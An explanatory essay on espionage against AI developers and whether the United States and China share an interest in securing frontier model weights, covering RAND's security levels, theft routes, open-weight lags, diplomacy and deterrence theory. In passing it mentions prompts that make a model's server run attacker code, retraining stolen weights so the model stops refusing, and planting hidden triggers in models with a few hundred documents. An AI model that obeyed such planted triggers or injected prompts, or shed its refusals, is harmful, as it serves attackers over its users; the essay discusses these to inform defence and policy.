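# Espionage and the shared interest in keeping AI model weights secure

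## What are model weights, and how well are they guarded?

Espionage against artificial intelligence (AI) companies is the covert taking of their models, designs or know-how by a foreign state or anyone else. Much of the concern centres on the file containing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with this file and suitable computers can run the model. Rival states share an interest in weight security, the measures that prevent unauthorised copying of such files, because a criminal gang or terrorist group could use a very capable model against either of them. But each state's intelligence service also gains by copying the other side's weights. The United States and China are the main case, since their companies build most of the frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to use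 cyber espionage to steal company secrets for commercial advantage, which is the closest precedent for a promise not to steal weights.

### What a copied file is worth

A language model is a very long calculation. It turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture, but training sets the weights, which are the multipliers in the calculation. The weights start out random. A training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over terabytes of text. Everything the model can do afterwards, from writing code to answering chemistry questions, depends on the resulting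 weights.

Almost all the expense of a model's weights lies in finding them. RAND, an American research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), whose terms most later work on the subject uses. RAND estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, as well as the data collection and research that came before it.

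The thief still has to run the model. RAND names only two requirements, computing power and knowledge of the architecture, and considers the architecture a weak barrier, since many employees know it and a thief might infer it from the file itself. A frontier model can take up terabytes, far more than one chip holds, so in practice the thief also needs someone who can set up software to split the calculation across many chips and keep it working. Free software of this kind exists for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A small group with rented machines could probably run one copy, which may be enough to attack a hospital network. A state that wanted the model for its whole army or economy would need data centres.

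Stolen weights also become outdated. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. On that trend, a developer can match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power used to train it. A thief gets one model as it was on the day of the theft, and only part of the knowledge needed to train the next one.

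An owner cannot take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft, and further copies cost almost nothing. A company filters dangerous requests, keeps logs and closes accounts on its own servers, so these controls don't apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere. RAND therefore describes leaks as irreversible, and sees no value in guarding any particular copy of a model once the model is public.

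### RAND's routes, attackers and levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 routes by which an attacker could get at weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking methods, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, phishing a password, or finding a forgotten copy on a less secure server. A few are specific to AI, such as a prompt that causes the server to run the attacker's code. Others use human or physical means, including bribery, blackmail, a planted job candidate, tampered equipment, interception of a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and even an armed break-in. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these routes against real targets. Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign that stole trade secrets from Google and other American companies, relied on targeted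 phishing. Because the routes are independent, blocking one doesn't block the others. Strong encryption doesn't protect against a bribed engineer, for example, and one careless backup can expose weights that are otherwise well guarded.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

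| Level | Operation that it should withstand | Who mounts such operations | Example of a measure added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Weights kept on servers only, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
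| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The strongest states, for a handful of top priorities | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most against rival states. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. Stealing weights from a laboratory at SL3 could therefore be routine for such a state, while stealing them from one at SL4 would probably require one of its few top-priority operations.

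The upper levels are hard to reach because a commercial model has to stay online. A company can lock up a spare copy, but the copy that serves customers sits on machines connected to the internet, and the chips have to decrypt the weights before they can compute with them. The proposed remedy is confidential computing, in which special hardware decrypts the weights inside a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was promising but judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. The limit on outgoing data relies on the file's size. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out ten megabits per second, copying it takes more than eighteen days, while the text of an answer is small enough to pass easily. Some of the experts thought such limits very useful and nearly free of side effects, while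 others called them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work.

Disagreement grew with the security level. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024 RAND held that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that anyone who tried would probably need help from the national security agencies.

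### What has changed since 2024

Work on SL5 has moved from defining it towards planning how to reach it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than fifty participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, who are working on a technical roadmap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, sets out a first version of a standard and warns that developers who want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029 have to start now. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that operators could build strongly protected sites for running models today, with proven technology. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which suits a defence ministry better than a company with millions of customers.

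The key components are still unfinished. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders from industry, government and research what the field most needed. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, both as work still to be done. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first. The top ranking of a policy goal suggests that the participants did not expect engineering alone to keep a determined state out. The paper discloses that three of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories.

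Attackers now have AI too. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. RAND classifies attackers by their number of specialists and their budget, so if models can do a specialist's work, a gang with a million dollars may come to operate like a state agency, and a laboratory at SL3 would be less safe from criminals than its rating implies. The evidence for this is still thin. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his April testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lohn (2026) considered it unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and called the prospect that AI will greatly boost Chinese intrusions more hypothetical than realised.

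Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also extend RAND's scale from weights to the techniques developers use to improve their models. These techniques are harder to guard. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a thief may need only a short talk with the right person to learn it.

### Where developers stand in 2026

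Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published the most detail. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out a standard meant to protect weights against non-state attackers, which the company first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic published a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. According to the commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy requires protection against insiders and names SL4 among the measures that the whole industry ought to adopt, though he doubts that it will lead Anthropic to do as much on its own. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds some progress towards SL4 in the weight security section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* of the same month. Only approved programs may run, and outgoing data is capped, though the cap is enforced in the network and RAND recommends enforcing it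 in hardware. Anthropic's next report, in August, has an appendix on weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog rud.is, attributes more of that report's changes to the models' growing skill at hacking than to anything else.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how well these measures work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits details of current protections to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but means the public has to take the company's word. OpenAI has disclosed less. Its Preparedness Framework requires extra security for models that reach its highest risk category, "Critical", even if the company never releases them. However, *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the specifics vague or missing.

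The same essay rates the frontier companies at about SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a lower personal estimate. Most of the companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and some lagged far behind. The speaker added that no public statement settles the matter. Neither source describes an audit, but both put typical defences below the level that RAND considers necessary against a state's standard operations. Some critics consider this tolerable for now. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post, argues that SL3 suits current models because the pressing danger is that criminals steal weights and publish them. It also argues that real assurance would take SL5, but that a careful company adopting SL5 alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals.

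Written commitments are common among American developers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, also covers twelve companies and treats weight security as a common element of their policies. Nine of them are American-owned: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and Magic. The others are Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. Most of these commitments are voluntary. Lohn finds that state laws in California and New York address cyber defence only in generic terms, and federal rules do not fill the gap.

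METR's comparison does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai or any other Chinese developer. METR collects only one type of document, so these companies could have made pledges in another form. *Closing the AI Security Gap* discusses Anthropic and OpenAI but rates no Chinese laboratory, so the defences of Chinese developers are much harder to place on RAND's scale. Many of their models need guarding only until release, when the weights become public, but any model that a developer keeps private still needs protection. Lohn describes a Chinese strategy of offering free models that are good enough for many uses, and notes that Chinese companies now lead among open models. The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, found in July 2026 that the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months.

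### The record of thefts

RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Neither leak is known to have been a state operation. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

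The incidents that *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists for the spring of 2026 do not change that finding, though they came close to the weights. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had withheld from general release. The group could use the model, but the essay does not report that the group copied the weights. In March a misconfigured publishing system had revealed information about the same model early, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Three years earlier, a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology.

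The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and several national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that did discover a theft would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. As one remedy, Anthropic (2026) recommends a law that would class the unauthorised removal of weights as a "critical safety incident".

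American developers' public complaints against Chinese ones are mostly about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. The distiller sends questions to the model through its ordinary service and never enters the systems where the weights are stored. This copies some of the model's abilities, but it produces a different and usually weaker model, whereas someone who steals the weights has the original. RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all accused Chinese companies of it, but whether it legally counts as theft remains an open question.

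## How far does a state want its rival's weights to be secure?

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, so the best guide to what a thief could do with them is how attackers already use models that anyone can download. Those attacks give a state good reason to want its rival's laboratories protected from criminals, though it is less clear how much safety this would bring, because a similar model may soon be free to download. The state may also still want its own spies to be able to steal the weights.

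### Why a leak abroad is a danger at home

A stolen copy runs without the company's filters, but it will usually still refuse dangerous requests, because the company's training to refuse them is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further so that it stops refusing. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that researchers with small computing budgets and varying expertise have made open-weight models more capable and adapted them for harmful uses in biology and hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a similar warning. A criminal with stolen weights could do the same, starting from a better model than any available for download.

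The victims need not live in the country where the model was made. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the hackers didn't have to steal them, but stolen weights could be used across borders just as easily. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, imagine a more frightening case, in which a rogue actor trains a language model further in biochemistry, uses it to invent a pathogen, and then makes and releases it. An epidemic that began this way would threaten both China and the United States, whichever country's laboratory had lost the model.

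States have helped rivals guard dangerous materials before. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia became a danger to everyone after the Soviet Union collapsed, and that the United States helped Russia contain them through the Nunn–Lugar programme. The United States acted out of self-preservation, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the same motive could lead it to urge China to keep track of its AI chips.

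Weights differ from uranium in two ways that weaken the comparison. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. The United States also had no military need for Russia's uranium because it had plenty of weapons material of its own, whereas a state that is behind in AI would benefit greatly from its rival's best model.

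### What the two governments have said

Washington stated the shared interest most plainly in May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026). The immediate worry was Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. According to AsiaOne, officials feared that criminals or terrorists could use it to disrupt markets and the global financial system, and the Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to fix their software.

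Bessent's phrase "get a hold of" could describe a criminal stealing a model's weights or opening an account under a false name. These problems need largely different remedies, and weight security helps only with the first.

He also said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and he didn't think they would be happening if China had the same lead. He wanted to settle American best practices and values first and then spread them to the rest of the world. The leading country has an obvious reason to take this view, since its laboratories hold most of what is worth stealing. Chinese officials could reasonably see the proposal as a request to help protect an American advantage.

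Beijing confirmed much less. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but that by September the Chinese government had not published a clear agenda. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so this is not a hostile reading. American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics on the summit's schedule, though The Wire China notes that this was not officially confirmed. The Chinese account of the leaders' first meeting stressed Taiwan.

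China's later statements came closer to Bessent's. In July Xi urged countries to prevent malicious uses of AI, and the chair's statement at the same Shanghai conference called for cooperation against its abuse by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks. After a second summit in September, the Chinese summary mentioned jointly preventing misuse, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November Bessent described a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. These statements concern misuse in general, and a commitment to guard weights would go further.

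Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising subject for the new dialogue, and thinks the obstacles are more political than technical. She lists several from the summer of 2026. Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies after claims that they had distilled American models, and China's Ministry of Commerce called such ideas hegemonism. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Governments that suspect each other's software of containing backdoors will not easily take each other's advice on securing a model.

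### What American and Chinese scholars say

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Two American and two Chinese participants have published short essays on whether their governments could work together against misuse of AI by non-state actors. None of the four speaks for a government. All of them favour cooperation, as one would expect from people who attend such a dialogue, so their reservations are more informative than their agreement.

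In the lead essay of *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan observes that American and Chinese laboratories develop and run the vast majority of the world's top models, so two governments could affect most of the supply. He wants them to agree on common rules for what models may output, share information about people who try to misuse them, and open an emergency line in case a third party attacks one country while posing as the other. Common rules would prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal looks for the least restrictive system in either country.

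The same logic applies to theft, though Chan doesn't make this argument. If two laboratories hold models of similar ability, a thief will target the less secure one, so spending more on the other's security achieves little. An American company at SL4 would give Americans limited protection if a comparable Chinese model were held at SL2, and the reverse holds for China.

O'Hanlon, the other American, is less hopeful. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear weapons easier to regulate, and he notes that nobody has created a verification system for the treaty banning biological weapons. He thinks measures against rogue actors will work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using new technology against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to live together, which shows how much he thinks stopping rogue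 actors depends on relations between the major powers.

Qi holds that cooperation against non-state actors would be no concession to a rival, but he says the work should concentrate on specific high-risk uses, proceed in small steps, and leave room for development, especially in poorer countries. He would rather strengthen institutions and technical safeguards than broadly limit the spread of AI abilities. Zheng comes closest to arguing for weight security. He argues that neither country need restrain its own AI development, because the aim is to limit outsiders' access to the most dangerous capabilities and to the inputs that enable them. Weights fit that description well. But he doubts that cooperation between two countries is enough, since AI spreads faster than any earlier strategic technology and attackers will exploit whichever system has the weakest rules.

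So the Chinese authors accept the goal but worry about how it would affect Chinese companies. These companies have gained users around the world by giving models away, and a rule against letting dangerous models spread could hurt them much more than Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell access and keep their best weights private.

### What a few months' delay is worth

Published models also limit what weight security can achieve. *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

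Most of the leading open models are Chinese. The highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's data in spring 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, and Moonshot published its weights on the day of release, 20 April. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Alibaba was the main exception among Chinese developers, offering Qwen 3.6 Plus, about 2.5 points behind Kimi, only through its own service.

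Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives longer lags for hacking and spatial reasoning than for general ability.

| Who measured | Ability | When | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Working out furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
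| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the harm that weight security prevents. Suppose a free model of equal ability appears L months after a company finishes its own, and a gang steals the company's model after s months. The theft puts the gang ahead by L − s months. If the gang can do harm worth h per month with the model, preventing the theft avoids harm of about h × (L − s). With a lag of four months and a theft after one, that is three months of harm, because after the fourth month the gang could download an equally good model. The same calculation applies to each later model, so a gang that could steal at will would always be a few months ahead of one that had to wait.

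This leaves out the effect on defenders. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed systems can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. A theft shortens that time, and the losses continue after the free model arrives because fewer repairs are finished by then. The Treasury planned to help the largest banks first, then the bigger regional banks, then small community banks. If thieves had taken Mythos in the first month, the community banks would have had the least time to prepare.

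Security fixes can themselves help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks. It did so for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Criminals therefore already have a capable tool for exploiting flaws like these without stealing any weights.

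The lag also depends on the attacker's equipment. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. A lone hacker with a home computer therefore waits longer for a comparable model, but stealing a frontier model would not help him much because he could not run it. Theft would help groups that can rent data-centre hardware, and they face the shorter lags in the table.

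In biology, the delay may do little more than postpone the danger, because a country cannot build up vaccines and hospital capacity in the few weeks a bank needs to install a repair. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism. If so, a theft that makes such a model available four months earlier adds four months of exposure to an attack that nobody is ready for, and publishing a similar model would create the same exposure indefinitely.

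### When secure weights buy more

The true lag could be longer than the estimates suggest. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also cautions that people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and poor hosting may make the models look worse than they are.

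All these lags also describe the past, because they give the age of the closed models that today's free models can match. The value of secure weights depends on how long free models will take to match today's closed models, which no test can measure yet.

The trend is just as uncertain. Epoch found that the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed from an earlier range of six to ten months. Epoch's figure for hacking in October was at the upper end of AISI's range.

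Secure weights are also worth more after a sudden jump in capability. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest leaps in hacking ability since its testing began, both in April 2026. Yet GPT-5.5 scored only about two points higher on Epoch's general index than GPT-5.4, released seven weeks earlier. A lag in general capability can therefore hide a large difference in hacking ability, the skill a criminal wants. In the formula, h rises sharply while L stays the same, so a few months of protection become valuable.

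Such a jump puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work, and AISI's preparation time benefits defenders who have access to the best closed systems. Chinese banks and power companies probably had less chance to use it, so a leak in its first months could have hurt them more than their American counterparts. China thus has a strong interest in Anthropic keeping the weights from criminals, but also a strong reason to want a copy itself.

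A change in release policy could matter most. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, a criminal would have to wait much longer for a free equivalent, and the weights inside Chinese laboratories would be more worth stealing. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026), based on unnamed sources, described meetings at which Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern over Mythos had spurred the discussions. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) argued that Beijing had not made up its mind. Xi had just given a speech calling for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable.

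On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed controls that would treat some weights as restricted exports. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the thresholds include training runs of 10²⁶ calculations, two trillion parameters (individual weights), and a place among the world's top ten models. A ministry spokesperson justified the plan partly by the risk that non-state actors would use such technology to attack infrastructure, a reason similar to the one Bessent gave in May. Beijing may also have other motives. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson said that it increasingly regards AI capabilities as strategic assets.

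The draft stops well short of banning open models. It exempts technology already in the public domain and would simplify procedures for other open-source exports, for example with automatic licences. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says exporters had to start registering immediately, before any final rule, and interprets this as a way for the ministry to collect data first. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to keep releasing models openly, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

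Companies were already changing what they release. Ding and Anderson report that by November, Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent had cut back hacking functions in its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing a dangerous skill may lengthen the lag in that skill even if a model's general ability stays close to the frontier. How much this helps depends on how easily someone can train the skill back in, and research that Loke and Casper describe suggests that some of it could return.

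Weight security and release policy therefore depend on each other. If comparable models are soon free to download, a state gains only a few months by securing its laboratories, and a ban on publishing dangerous models doesn't help if criminals can steal them. Neither government has dealt with both problems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August that the White House's voluntary review examined some closed frontier models for hacking risks but apparently no open ones. The Wire China essay argues that open models are the better place to start because researchers anywhere can download and test them, so neither government has to rely on the other's claims. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the first red line be an agreement never to publish a model with the skill of an expert virologist.

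### The danger of a laboratory that no spy can enter

Some writers think it would be dangerous to make weights completely secure against a rival state. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to withstand well-funded terrorists and insiders who would leak a model out of conviction, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. They call security against a superpower "implausible" and think the attempt would do harm. It could take years of extreme effort. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and expelling them would send talent abroad. The remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear theft by a rival state less than publication of the weights, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to build biological weapons.

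Their deeper objection comes from their theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state about to build such a system would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance, much as nuclear powers hold back from a first strike.

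Spying supports this balance in two ways. It shows a state what its rival is building, which the state must know before it can credibly threaten to disable the project. It also helps the state distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only answers customers' questions, making it less likely to attack the wrong one. Perfect secrecy would prevent both. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such secrecy to missile defence during the Cold War, when each superpower feared that the other might become invulnerable and strike first. The superpowers limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar understandings against fortifying giant data centres.

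In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a related conclusion by examining the proposal that the United States should race to superintelligence in a crash programme, as it once raced to the atomic bomb. Supporters of the race assume that the winner could overcome even a nuclear power. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. If they could spy on it, they might steal its research and weights and keep pace, so the Americans would gain little from racing. If they could not, they might attack it before it was complete. Extreme security would make an attack more tempting, because it would probably mean gathering the whole project in one place, where a single strike could destroy it.

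They offer this as a reason not to race, and nowhere recommend leaving weights easy to steal. They would prefer that the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence, with enough verification for each to trust the other. But their argument implies that better weight security could increase the danger if the project it protected frightened a rival enough.

Both arguments depend on the strong assumption that AI will bring a sudden and decisive military advantage. If its benefits arrive gradually, a rival can keep up through its own work, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, and has no reason to go to war over a secure laboratory. Open models trail today's best closed models by months, and anyone with an account can test the closed models that companies sell. The fear of a closed laboratory makes most sense for models that a company has built but not yet shown to anyone.

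### Stealing, watching and breaking

The two arguments also differ in what stability requires. Under MAIM a state needs to know about its rival's project, while in *The Manhattan Trap* the follower needs to obtain the results. Weight security prevents the follower from copying the model but leaves other ways of learning about the project. Katzke and Futerman themselves think that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, given its energy use, buildings, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. A rival could see a great deal from outside and still be unable to copy the weights, but it would have to guess how capable the model was, and a frightened government may overestimate.

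Hendrycks and colleagues draw a similar line in their ladder of escalation. The lowest rung is spying on a developer's communications, devices and facilities. The next rung includes stealing weights and covertly attacking training runs, and the rungs above that are open cyberattacks and then physical strikes. If theft ranks with sabotage, a government could oppose it while accepting that rivals will spy on its laboratories.

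One reason to rank it there is that theft can speed up a race. Katzke and Futerman observe that a stolen model could let a follower close a gap quickly and at little cost. They also note that supporters of a fast American project justify it by the safety margin a lead provides, meaning time to test the system and fix its problems. If the follower is only weeks behind, nobody has that margin. Theft might lower the risk of a preventive attack by reassuring the follower, but it would do so by creating a very close race in which both sides have reason to neglect safety.

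This effect would grow if models took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of a model as skilled as an expert AI researcher, all working around the clock. With enough chips, a state that stole such a model could use it to produce the next one, so the stolen weights would lose their value more slowly than they do today.

The other objection is that a spy's access can usually also be used for sabotage. Anyone who breaks into a developer's internal network to read its messages is well placed to alter training data, corrupt weights or make chips fail. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage as following espionage, once the intruder knows what to target, and recommend that states prepare for it. Because training runs are hard to predict even without interference, a saboteur could pass off the damage as an ordinary failure.

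This helps MAIM work, since a threat of sabotage requires access, but it makes the watching much less reassuring to the side being watched. Suppose an American company finds a Chinese intruder in its systems. Its engineers cannot easily tell whether he came to look, copy or damage, and they may suspect him in every training run that went badly that year. A government that believes a rival has been sabotaging its most important project may retaliate for damage that was only bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the danger of misreading, and want each side to make its thresholds clear and allow inspections, so that states need not depend on spying alone. If a state could learn what it needed through inspection, the case for leaving laboratories open to its spies would be much weaker.

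A state that wants its rival to stop criminals but not intelligence agencies also faces a practical difficulty. At present, a laboratory at RAND's SL3 could in principle keep out a gang and still be open to a capable state. If AI makes gangs as capable as state agencies, a laboratory will need SL4 measures to stop them. Those measures would also block many operations by foreign intelligence services, so the state would have to give up some of its own access to keep its rival's weights safe from criminals.

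## Why does an intelligence service still gain by stealing them?

Access to a rival's laboratories lets a state's spies copy models, learn what the rival can do, and find weaknesses in systems that the rival's companies and armed forces rely on. A state that is behind in AI gains most from copying, while one that is ahead gains mainly from learning what the rival can do and finding weaknesses.

### Copying a model to use it

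Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this is changing because the best models now give a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. A stolen model could also help Chinese companies and weaken American ones abroad. But he describes China's incentives as mixed. Beijing blocks American AI services, and the US Commerce Secretary had just told the Senate that China had not bought any of the AI chips Washington had recently cleared for sale.

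The most valuable target is a model that its developer has not released, because the thief gets something that no customer can buy yet. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* singles out models in testing before release and specialised models that help with AI research.

Computing power limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model. The same article describes how Chinese developers could manage with fewer chips by using the stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones, a technique called distillation. Unlike someone distilling through a commercial service, a developer who holds the weights has no account to lose and can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which such services usually hide. Smuggling can also supply more chips. The Cipher Brief reports that a Houston businessman pleaded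 guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's AI chips, and that more than $50 million for the scheme came from China.

Stolen models also become outdated quickly. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones, so China would have to steal each new model to keep the advantage. A follower can catch up with its victim through theft, but it can pull ahead only if it has more chips to run the copies on or adds good research of its own.

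Beijing also worries that foreign models may carry their makers' political views or respond to hidden triggers, and Lohn notes that researchers have planted such triggers with only 250 documents. He adds that the code Anthropic accidentally exposed in the spring contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. An army would have to test a stolen model at length before relying on it. Hacking is a safer use because hackers soon find out whether an attack works.

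The United States has less to gain from copying Chinese models. Its companies' models are better overall, and anyone can download many of the best Chinese ones. The American gain is small but could grow, since a Chinese laboratory may be ahead in some narrow skill and Alibaba has begun to withhold the weights of its newest flagship model.

### Learning what the rival can do

Lohn thought that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do, because Anthropic had kept it off general sale. A country that is behind in AI needs to know this to decide how urgently to fix its banks' software and how much to spend on catching up, while the leading country wants to know how much of its lead remains. Chinese companies publish many models, but the American government cannot download what they hold back or what the Chinese army has built with them.

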